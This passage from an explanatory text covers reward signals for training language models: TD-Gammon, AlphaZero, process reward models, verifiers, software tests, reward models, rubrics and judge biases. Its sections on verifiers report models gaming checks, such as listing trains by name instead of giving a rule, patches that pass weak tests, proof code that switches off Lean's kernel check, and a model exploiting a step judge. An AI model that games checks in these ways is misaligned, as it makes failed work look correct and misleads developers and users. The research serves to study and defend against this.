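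But Samuel's program had no reward for winning. He fixed the weight of the piece advantage and hoped that this would keep the other weights sensible. Sutton and Barto point out that the scores could still agree with each other perfectly while having little to do with winning. In the extreme case, the adjustable weights could cancel out the fixed one and give every position the same score. Samuel found that the program sometimes got worse as it played against itself, and he had to reset its largest weight to zero. He thought that this jolted the program out of a dead end in its search for better weights. Sutton and Barto suggest that the reset may instead have moved the program away from scores that were consistent but useless.

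TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM, learned from the results of its games. A neural network estimated the chances of each possible result from any position. The program scored the position each legal move would lead to, about 20 for a typical roll, and played the move with the best estimate. After each move it adjusted the previous estimate towards the new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted the last estimate towards the actual result. Tesauro wrote in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) that the network started with random weights and played both sides. Its first games could last thousands of moves, while games between people usually take 50 or 60.

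After 200,000 games, a version of TD-Gammon that received only the raw positions of the pieces matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program. Neurogammon had learned from expert games and used features that Tesauro designed by hand. Later versions of TD-Gammon added those features and a short search. Version 2.1 lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games. Leading players also adopted some of TD-Gammon's opening moves, which its value function had rated above the experts' usual choices.

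DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Given a position, its network returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search explores continuations and uses the estimate to judge the positions where it stops. Training moves the probabilities towards the moves that the search explored most, so the search acts as the judge of moves. But AlphaZero trains the value estimate on the final result of each game, so this part of its learning is a Monte Carlo method. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish 155 times and lost 6 times.

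| Program | What judged a finished game | What judged a position | What trained the judge of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program | Nothing | A weighted sum of features | The score from a search one full move later |
| TD-Gammon | The rules of backgammon | A network's estimate of the result | The next estimate, and the real result at the end |
| AlphaZero | The rules of the game | A network's estimate of the result | The real result |

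### When errors in the values grow

Temporal-difference learning corrects its estimate of one state's value using its estimate for a later state. With a fixed policy and a separate table entry for each state, the estimates still converge on the true values if the updates are small enough. But backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, far too many for a table. A network has to use the same parameters for many positions, so correcting the value of one changes the values of others.

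A two-state example from Sutton and Barto shows how this can go wrong. The value of the first state is a parameter w, and the value of the second is 2w. Every reward is zero, so both values should be zero. Suppose w starts at 10, the discount factor is 0.99, and each update corrects a tenth of the error. A step from the first state to the second looks like an improvement from 10 to 19.8, so the learner raises w to 10.98. This also raises the second value to 21.96, which makes the next error larger. If the learner is trained only on this step, w passes 1,000 within 50 updates. Smaller updates slow the growth but don't stop it.

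The learner would recover if it also trained on what happens after the second state, because the missing rewards would pull w back down. Sutton and Barto trace the danger to what they call the *deadly triad*: values that share parameters, updates that rely on existing estimates, and training on steps in different proportions from those the policy would produce. A learner can avoid the instability by dropping any one of them. Monte Carlo methods don't rely on existing estimates, but they usually learn more slowly. DeepMind's 2015 program for Atari video games kept all three and reduced the instability by calculating its targets with an older copy of the network, which stayed fixed for a while.

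### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

A learner often has to estimate the value of a state from its best action. *Q-learning*, a widely used method, takes the highest estimated action value in the next state as that state's value. If the estimates contain random errors, the highest one is more likely to be an overestimate.

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is −1 only if both errors are negative, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is +1. The higher estimate therefore averages 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5, even though both actions are worth 0. With ten such actions, the highest estimate averages 0.998.

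Sutton and Barto show the effect on behaviour. An agent can stop at once for a return of 0 or move to a state with many actions, whose rewards vary widely but average −0.1. Moving on is always a mistake, but Q-learning chose it most of the time early in training, because some of the actions had given high rewards by chance, and still chose it too often at the end.

Hado van Hasselt's remedy, from 2010, is to keep two sets of estimates that learn from separate experience. One set chooses the action, and the other supplies its value. In the example with two worthless actions, the second set's error is unrelated to the choice, so its estimates average 0, the correct value. This *double estimator* removed almost all of the harm in Sutton and Barto's test. It needs twice the memory but no extra computation per step. It can also underestimate a state's value, because the first set sometimes chooses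 an action that isn't the best, and even an accurate value for that action is too low for the state.

### Process reward models

A partly written solution to a mathematics problem is also a state. If a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the state's value is the probability that the model will reach the correct answer from there. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* defines the step scores of a *process reward model* as this probability. Such a model scores every step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the complete answer.

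The best-known experiment on these models, reported in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), used a slightly different definition. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people check whether each step of a solution was correct, and trained a model to predict their verdicts. A step's correctness does not determine its value. A wrong step has a high value if the model writing the solution usually corrects the mistake later, and a correct step has a low value if that model rarely reaches the right answer from there.

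The team used its judges to pick the best of many finished solutions. A judge trained on steps picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for a judge trained on final answers. The two judges had learned from different data, so the team also trained small judges on identical solutions and changed only the labels. The large step judge supplied these labels because human labels cost too much. Labels for each step gave better results than labels for whole solutions, whatever the amount of data.

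Whole-solution labels from the large judge were in turn clearly better than a simple check of the final answer. A likely reason is that the check accepts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues caution that the MATH problems they used may exaggerate this weakness, so the benefit of step labels over answer checks could be smaller on other problems.

Developers can avoid the cost of human labels by using a Monte Carlo estimate of each step's value, which is the fraction of attempts continued from that step that reach the correct answer. For example, a solution to the problem of counting the divisors of 360 begins with the correct factorisation, 2³ × 3² × 5. A program has the model finish the solution eight times from this point, and six attempts reach the correct answer, 24, so the step gets a label of 0.75. The next step wrongly proposes to multiply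 the exponents. Only one of eight attempts from there reaches 24, so that step gets a label of 0.125. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains a model to predict such fractions at the end of each step.

The labels are noisy, however. With eight attempts from each step and a true value of 0.5, the typical error is about 0.18. The labels also take a lot of computing to produce, since a ten-step solution needs 80 further attempts.

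*AutoPSV* (2024) describes a method that needs fewer resources. It trains a model to predict, from each partial solution, how likely the final answer is to be correct. When the prediction falls sharply from one step to the next, the method labels the later step as the first error. The fall plays the same role as a negative temporal-difference error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) also learns from final answers alone, but it assumes that a solution is only as good as its worst step and learns which step that is. It did better than earlier methods of the same kind on several tasks.

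### Rewarding steps or only the answer

A step judge is riskier to use in training than in choosing among finished solutions, because a model in training can adapt to the judge's scores. Adding up the step scores is a simple way to train with them, but it rewards length. If every step scores 0.9, a ten-step solution gets 9 and a three-step solution gets 2.7, even though both are equally likely to be right. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that feedback on steps can produce overlong reasoning unless something limits the whole solution.

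Rewarding the change in value avoids this problem. A step that leaves the chance of success at 0.9 gets zero reward, and a step that lowers it gets a negative reward. Without discounting, this is the potential-based reward of Ng, Harada and Russell, with the value function as the potential. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) supports the same approach by proving that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward model when the developer can check answers or sample completions.

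The paper's main theorem casts doubt on the need for step labels. If the data cover the relevant solutions well enough, learning from final results takes no more data than learning from step rewards, up to a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps. If experiments find a gap between the two, the likely cause is the training algorithm rather than a lack of information in the final results. But this factor can be large in practice. If it grew with the square of the number of steps, learning from final results could take 10,000 times as much data for solutions of 100 steps.

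Textbooks and surveys from 2026 still present the choice between rewarding final answers and rewarding steps as a trade-off. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewards for final answers are easy to obtain wherever an automatic check exists, but they don't identify the step that caused a failure. Step rewards give more feedback, but they are harder to collect and easier to exploit when badly specified. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adds that step judges are difficult to train and can greatly increase the computation required.

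DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning training rewarded final results, showed that strong reasoning doesn't require a step judge. DeepSeek had tried step judges, called process reward models, and found them useful for ranking finished answers, but decided that the benefit didn't justify the extra computing in large-scale training. It also had trouble telling where one step ended and the next began, or whether a step was correct, and the model learned to exploit the judge. OpenAI has not published its full training method, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* infers from the company's earlier research that its reasoning models probably learned from rewards for both individual steps and final results.

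## Judging by rule: game results, tests and proof checkers

DeepSeek could train R1's reasoning on final results because a simple program could check them. Such a program is a *verifier*, a judge that returns pass or fail on whether an outcome is correct. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a verifier's verdicts as rewards to train a language model. Most verifiers are ordinary programs, but a language model can also be one.

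### What a pass guarantees

A game's result gives the strongest guarantee of a correct judgment, because the rules of the game define winning. A chess program that delivers checkmate has won by definition. The result is a less reliable measure of how well the program played, since a program can win with poor play if its opponent plays worse.

A proof checker gives the next strongest guarantee. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that a computer normally checks it. Lean is a widely used language for writing these proofs, and a small program at its core, the kernel, checks every step. A pass means that the theorem, exactly as stated in the file, follows from the axioms. If someone wants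 to prove a claim about all whole numbers but types in a claim about even numbers, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong claim.

A match with a reference answer guarantees less. If a model passes on the question about the divisors of 360, we know that it wrote 24, but not that the reference answer is correct or that the model's reasoning was sound. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a check reveals about reasoning. In its task, a set of rules allows or blocks an action by a software agent, and a model has to explain the decision by citing the facts behind it. A program can work out exactly which facts mattered, so the researchers knew which of two explanations was better. A verifier that checked only the decision scored the worse explanation higher 50.4% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance.

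Of these three judges, software tests usually guarantee the least. Each test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one, but most programs have to handle far more inputs than anyone can test. A function that is supposed to sort any list can pass three tests by returning three sorted lists stored in its code.

Developers can make this harder by hiding the tests from the model. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), a model earned a reward only if its code passed every hidden test, including tests of new behaviour that the project's own tests didn't cover. Training on these rewards seems to have made the model more careful. On one set of programming tasks, it ran tests after its last change to the code in 91.9% of attempts, up from 83.9% before training. In one case, the untrained version looked up an entry under the wrong name,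 ran the existing tests and reported that the change worked. The trained version wrote the same line, but then ran its own temporary test, which failed, and fixed the mistake.

### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. He had produced it with Anthropic's model Claude as 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in the Lean community blog post *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

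They first checked the statement. *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), a German news article from KIberblick, points out that Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted, so Alpöge could not have worded the theorem to suit his proof. Dozens of people then compiled the code and got the same file, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the one in Mathlib. Finally, several proof checkers written in different programming languages checked the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

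According to KIberblick, nobody had understood the proof at that point. With a judge this strong, people can accept a result without trusting its author or following the argument. This also makes proof checkers attractive for training, because a learner can try very strange methods without being rewarded for a false proof.

The check on the statement is the easiest part to skip. The Lean community took its four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard about interpreting AI-written Lean code. The post discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released the month before, many with Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mastodon, Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of 290 theorems the code doesn't state the paper's main result. In one paper, OpenAI announced a proof of Lech's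 conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't confirm the conjecture itself, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

A machine-checked proof can differ slightly from the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how fast any program can solve a certain kind of logic puzzle with n on-off switches. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that the paper gives a running time of 2^O(n log log n / √log n), while the Lean proof establishes the slightly slower 2^O(n (log log n)² / √log n). Either running time would refute the hypothesis, but readers have to compare the paper with the code to see that they differ. A month after the announcement, no person had confirmed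 the proof.

The software around a proof checker can also let a bad proof through. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes a benchmark task whose grader accepted a Lean proof after code inside the proof had switched off the kernel's check. The checkers of the Riemann proof avoided this by working on an exported copy with no code to run.

### How a small error rate can spoil half the rewards

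A *false positive* is a wrong outcome that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct outcome that it rejects. The damage from a given rate of false positives depends on how often the learner succeeds.

Suppose a learner solves 1% of its problems, and the verifier passes every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. The verifier judges 99% of the attempts correctly, but it passes 99 wrong answers along with the 100 right ones, so almost half of the rewards go to wrong answers.

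In general, the share of passes that are right is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of attempts that are right, s is the share of right attempts that pass, and f is the share of wrong attempts that pass. With f fixed at 1%, the formula gives these results:

| Attempts that are right | Passes that are wrong, if every right attempt passes | Passes that are wrong, if half the right attempts pass |
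|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 15.3% |
| 1% | 49.7% | 66.4% |
| 0.1% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

A pass from the same verifier is therefore much less reliable on a hard problem than on an easy one, and false negatives make it even less reliable. GRPO makes this worse by giving an answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one in a group of eight to pass. On a very hard problem, that answer is probably a false positive.

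False positives also limit what a developer can gain by drawing many answers and keeping one that passes. Suppose each answer to a problem has a 1% chance of being right, and the same verifier has no false negatives. In 100 draws, at least one answer passes 87% of the time. But only about half of the passing answers are right, so the user gets a right answer 44% of the time, compared with 63% with a perfect verifier. With unlimited draws, the success rate would reach 100% with the perfect verifier but only about 50% with the faulty one. Stroebl and colleagues described this ceiling for programming problems in 2024.

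### Listing the cases instead of finding the rule

False positives are a bigger problem when one strategy produces them on many tasks. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found such a strategy in a set of 1,000 puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and gives their directions, east or west. The model has to write a short rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual verifier checks that the model's rule gives each train in the puzzle the right direction. An answer that lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, even though it contains no rule.

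To find these lists, the researchers renamed every train and car, left properties such as colour unchanged, and tested each answer again. A real rule still works, but a list fails because it uses the old names. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano gave 368 answers that passed the first check and failed the second, while the larger GPT-5 gave 4. GPT-5 Mini gave none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. Some of the answers looked like rules but named one particular car from each eastbound train.

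None of the models that the team classed as trained without RLVR gave such answers. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the team had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three open models known to have had RLVR gave none either. In a more convincing experiment, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with the usual verifier and one with a verifier that renamed the trains. From about step 250, the first copy's reward kept rising while its score on the renamed puzzles levelled off. By the end, the gap between them was about 3.5 points out of 10, while the second copy showed almost no gap. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of puzzle, but since the two runs differed only in the verifier, it is good evidence that the usual verifier caused the shortcut.

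### Tests that accept wrong programs

SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, is drawn from the history of real software projects. For each task, developers had fixed a reported problem and added tests that failed before the fix and passed after it. A model gets the report and writes a *patch*, a change to the code, which succeeds if it passes the tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people have vetted. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), 93 annotators reviewed 1,699 tasks and flagged 61.1% for unfair tests, but they looked only for tests that might reject a valid patch.

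Rajan checked 49 of the selected tasks for the opposite error, in which tests accept a patch that doesn't solve the problem. Rajan had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, try to write such patches, then ran each one that passed alongside the developers' fix to compare their behavior. In 11 tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the developers' fix. With a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share rose to an average of 57.8% over three runs.

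These rates depend on how much help the attacking model gets. Both models could see the first 30 lines of the developers' fix, and without them the stronger model's rate fell to 32.0%. A patch that behaves differently may also be a valid alternative. The rates are 8.2% for the weaker model and 21.8% for the stronger one if we count only differences on inputs that the problem report describes. The sample came from 2 of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the rate for the whole benchmark could be quite different.

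The first version of Rajan's paper gave a rate of 28.6%, and other papers still cite figures close to it. Rajan corrected the rate after the comparison with the developers' fixes showed that 3 of the 14 suspect tasks had accepted only the real fix. In those three tasks, the attacking model's attempt to cheat had produced the right answer.

Wrong passes seem to be less common when the model is trying to solve the problem. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from leading models on another benchmark, DeepSWE, and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. This is a lower bound, because a patch counted as wrong only if it failed on something the instructions required and several model reviews agreed that it was wrong. TestJack, a separate audit with different models and criteria, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts, so the true rate is very uncertain.

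Some wrong solutions have passed their tests and ended up in training data. Developers trained the programming model SWE-agent-LM-32B on solutions that had passed their tests. Rajan examined 873 of these solutions, and a reviewing model judged 60 of them (6.9%) to be wrong. One recognised the random numbers that the test used and returned answers from a stored table. Another removed security checks from a login system.

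Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how much such passes matter in training, and registered the design and main analyses in advance. Zhang trained a small model on 250 short Python problems in two sets of five runs, with 400 steps per run. The sets differed only in the tests used for the reward. One set used the problems' original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about a hundred automatically generated tests per problem.

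On new problems, the models trained with the larger test suites did only 0.20 percentage points better, and the statistical upper limit on the difference was 0.75 points. The original tests did reward bad code, however. Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward despite failing the larger suite and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. The others were not clearly wrong, partly because the larger suite also contains errors.

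The false positives did not become more common during training, and the model had already written the same wrong programs before training began. Training therefore seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to look for weak tests. The results may differ from those of Helff and colleagues because a list of trains works on every puzzle, so a model that discovers this strategy can reuse it, whereas a wrong program that passes three tests on one problem is no help on the next. Zhang's models were also smaller, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for larger models or longer training.

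### Tests that reject right programs

False negatives are common in software tests too. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training programming models. Two language models looked for tests that required more than the task description did. They then wrote patches that followed the description but differed from the developers' fix in the suspected extra requirement, and ran the tests. At least one model concluded that the tests reject a correct fix in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%), and both did in 963. Most of the repairs added the missing requirement to the description and left the tests unchanged.

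The problem may get worse as developers use language models to write more of the tests and answer keys. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that test suites written by several models accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, mainly because the models invented requirements. The same models were much better at judging whether an individual program was correct.

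A simpler experiment helps to explain the difference. The researchers gave models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged one word at a time or listed all the words that fit. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both omissions and wrong inclusions, the largest model scored 0.77 for judging and 0.48 for listing. Models scored about 0.99 when the researchers asked them to write the rule as a program. They could express the rule correctly but were bad at producing the full set of answers it allows. Software tests are harder still, because the description often contains no simple rule for a model to restate.

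Missing answers are also hard to notice. A reviewer can question a wrong entry in an answer key but has to think of a missing one unprompted. When the team planted both kinds of error in answer keys, reviewing models found the wrong entries six to seven times as often as the omissions. Omissions also hurt training. A model-written key lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on a task with a complete list of right answers and by 18.5 points on a task about synonyms, although the dictionary used as the standard for the synonym task is itself incomplete.

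One safeguard is to run a model-written test suite on a program known to be correct and discard the suite if it rejects the program. Without this check, the suites rejected between 58% and 92% of correct programs. The suites that passed it rejected 5% or less, but only 5% to 39% of suites passed. The team's main results are for models that answered without reasoning first. Reasoning nearly eliminated the gap between judging and listing for GPT-5.1 on the word lists, but did not improve the test suites it wrote.

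### Tasks that no rule can check

Many tasks have no verifier. Lean could check whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is valid, but no proof checker can check whether the proof's ideas are interesting or an explanation of it is clear.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They note rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to check, but when they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. RLVR is a plausible cause of this gap, since it can reward a model directly only where a verifier exists. But the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. Open-ended research also takes longer and is messier than most tasks with a verifier, and some of what a model learns from mathematics and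 programming may carry over to it.

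## Judging by a trained model: reward models, language-model judges and rubrics

For tasks without a verifier, such as giving medical advice or writing stories, developers use a trained model as the judge. The model can learn from examples of better and worse answers, or developers can give it a description of what a good answer contains. This makes automatic judging possible for almost any task, but the judge is only predicting whether an answer is good, so it can pass a bad answer because it looks like a good one.

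### Reward models

A *reward model* learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs, normally with the Bradley–Terry model. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with a part that outputs a single number. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT demonstrated what is now the standard sequence for language models. Developers first train the language model on demonstrations, then fit a reward model to people's rankings, and finally use its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

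A reward model can learn people's preferences only from the comparisons it is trained on. If the preferred answers were both more accurate and more polite, the data don't show which quality people cared about, and the model may learn to reward either. It also gives a score without reasons, so a developer can't easily tell which quality it learned to reward.

### Language-model judges

A general language model can judge answers without this training. In *pairwise grading*, it reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. In *single-answer grading*, it reads one answer and gives it a mark or judges it correct or incorrect. Pairwise grading doesn't require the judge to keep to a consistent scale, but comparing every pair in a group of eight answers takes 28 calls to the judge, while marking each answer separately takes 8.

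The use of such verdicts in training goes back to Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. The researchers wrote a short list of principles about harmful behaviour. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers using these principles, and was trained on the rewritten versions. It then wrote pairs of answers, and a language model chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle from the list. These choices, called *AI feedback*, replaced human comparisons about harmfulness in training a reward model, but people still judged which answers were more helpful.

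In single-answer grading, a judge does much better with a reference answer, because otherwise it has to work out the right answer itself. *No Free Labels* (2025) tested this on an existing set of questions with corrected answers and on 160 new questions about business and finance. Judges agreed with experts much more closely on questions they could answer themselves.

### Rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria that replaces one broad judgement of quality with several narrow ones. A language-model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Criteria that describe something bad have negative weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Constitutional AI, which applied the same principles to every task, whereas a rubric is usually specific to one question.

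Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, give the scoring rule of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians:

r = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / W

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, vⱼ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not, and W is the sum of the positive weights. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1.

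Suppose someone asks what to do about a small burn from a hot pan. The rubric gives 5 points for saying to hold the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes, 3 for saying to cover it with a clean dressing, and 2 for explaining when to see a doctor. It subtracts 4 points for recommending ice. The positive weights add up to 10.

| What the answer contains | Sum of weights | Reward |
|---|---|---|
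| Water, dressing, doctor and ice | 5 + 3 + 2 − 4 = 6 | 0.6 |
| Water and doctor | 5 + 2 = 7 | 0.7 |
| Dressing and doctor | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0.5 |
| Water only | 5 | 0.5 |
| Ice only | −4 | −0.4 |

The third and fourth answers tie, although the third leaves out the most important step. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) warns that a learner can exploit this by meeting easy criteria to make up for missing a critical one. One remedy is to group criteria so that they count only if the answer meets all of them, but then an answer that meets most of a group gets no credit for the criteria it meets.

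Researchers also use other versions of the formula. Mahmoud and colleagues divide by the sum of the weights' absolute values and give an answer credit for each bad thing it avoids. In the example, this turns a reward of r into (10r + 4)/14, so the first two answers get 0.71 and 0.79. The order stays the same, and so do the advantages in GRPO, which don't depend on the reward's zero point or unit. The version in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* raises any negative reward to 0. An answer that recommends only ice then gets the same reward as a blank page, so training no longer favors the blank page.

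### Training a judge without new human labels

Human comparisons are expensive, and they go out of date as models improve. Developers can avoid them by constructing pairs of answers in which they already know which answer is better. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) describes a simple way to do this for writing tasks. The better answer responds to the full request, while the worse one responds to a copy with some of the requirements removed, so it probably fails to meet those requirements.

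Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, used constructed pairs to train a language-model judge that explains its verdicts. They took 20,582 instructions that people had written to chatbots. For each instruction, a model wrote a normal answer, then changed the instruction slightly and wrote a good answer to the changed version. For example, an instruction to compare two loans over ten years might become one to compare them over five. The second answer is well written but doesn't follow the original instruction.

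The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, then compared each pair up to 15 times, giving its reasons before each verdict. The team kept one explanation that led to the correct choice, or discarded the pair if none did. They trained the original model on these explanations, used the improved judge to produce new ones, and repeated the process.

After five rounds, the judge's score on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers, had risen from 75.4 to 88.3. A majority vote over 32 verdicts raised it to 88.7. The same model scored 85.6 after similar training on about 10,000 human annotations. The judge improved much less on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people's preferences, rising from 77.8% to 78.9%, or 79.5% with the vote. The constructed pairs seem to have taught the judge to notice answers that miss the point, which matters more on RewardBench than when people choose between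 two reasonable answers.

In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to questions about images. For descriptions, a model made the worse answer by inserting errors, such as a wrong number or colour. For questions with short answers, the team treated the model's most common answer as the better one. They kept a pair only if the judge chose correctly with the answers in either order. Over four rounds, an 11-billion-parameter judge's score on one benchmark rose from 0.383 to 0.538, about level with a 90-billion-parameter model from the same family. The judge barely improved at judging safety, which neither kind of pair was designed to teach.

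Published expert writing is another source of pairs. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, removed a section from good computer science papers and had language models write a replacement. Two leading models, acting as judges, preferred the replacement to the expert's original 63.5% to 84.6% of the time. When the judges used rubrics that a language model had written for each section, they scored the replacement higher every time. The rubrics listed the claims and results that a section should mention, so attempts to cover the whole paper scored well and experts lost points for leaving things out.

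The team then had a language model revise the instructions for writing rubrics so that the experts' sections would score higher than the machine-written replacements. In each round, they gave the model the examples where the replacements still scored higher. After five rounds on 8 papers, the average difference between the experts' scores and the replacements' scores on 5 other papers had risen from −4.2 to +2.76. The new rubrics gave credit for selection and economy instead of coverage.

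The researchers also trained a 27-billion-parameter model on such rubrics and preferred its writing to the untrained model's. In blind comparisons, they chose its versions of sections from their own papers by 16 to 2, and its story continuations by 19 to 1. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the samples were small and the researchers were testing their own method. On Wikipedia articles, the model's score rose with training from 2.7 to only 4.0, on a scale where the human text gets 10.

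The method also assumes that expert text differs from machine text only in quality. A judge could instead learn to recognise phrasing that shows a person wrote the text. Li and colleagues instructed the model that revised the rubrics to avoid such superficial signs, but their tests don't show how well this worked. *StoryAlign* (2026) tried training a reward model directly on human stories paired with machine stories. Training converged quickly but the model performed worse than hoped, as would happen if the two kinds of text were too easy to tell apart.

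### Order, length and the judge's own style

Many judges choose differently when the same two answers appear in the opposite order. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, without allowing ties. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most stable judge and 53% for the least stable.

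A judge can have a high rate of reversals without favouring one position overall. If it always picks the first answer on 20 close pairs and always picks the second on 20 others, the preferences cancel out. *Position bias* is the overall preference that remains after such cancelling. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured it for 21 judges as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favour one position. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for the small model Qwen 3 8B.

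The direction of position bias can also change with the task. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). On a set of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model favoured the second position in 273 of the 300 cases where it clearly chose by position. A fixed correction for favouring the first position would therefore have made the bias on those summaries worse.

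Developers commonly judge each pair of answers in both orders and treat a reversal as a tie. This makes sense because a reversal usually means the judge can't tell which answer is better. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), judges' verdicts in the original order were right on 47% to 51% of the pairs where swapping changed the verdict, and on only 60% to 69% of the others. Repeating the question in the same order is even less useful. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that nearly always repeated their verdicts but had a position bias of more than 10 points.

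Judges' preference for longer answers seems to be less of a problem than it was. Studies from 2023 reported large effects, but for all 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*, the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found a mild preference, with the longer answer winning 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons. The judges in these studies chose between existing answers, so the results don't show that answers will stay short when a model trains on the verdicts.

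It is harder to establish whether judges favour their own answers. A judge might rank its own answer first because that answer is better, or because the judge makes the same mistake in grading the answer as in writing it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines *self-preference* as the extra probability that a judge favours its own worse answer, compared with a similarly bad answer from another model.

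*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Removing the rubric didn't weaken the effect, and showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced it by only about 8%. Judges favored answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, got a different result on a task where models made selections instead of writing text. Judges showed no self-preference when they didn't know who had made a selection. They gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, even when the labels were false. The two studies are compatible if judges prefer something familiar in the writing, such as its style or the kind of evidence it uses, because a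 bare selection lacks these clues. In that case, hiding authors' names would prevent the effect of labels but not the preference for familiar writing.

### Answers with almost nothing in them

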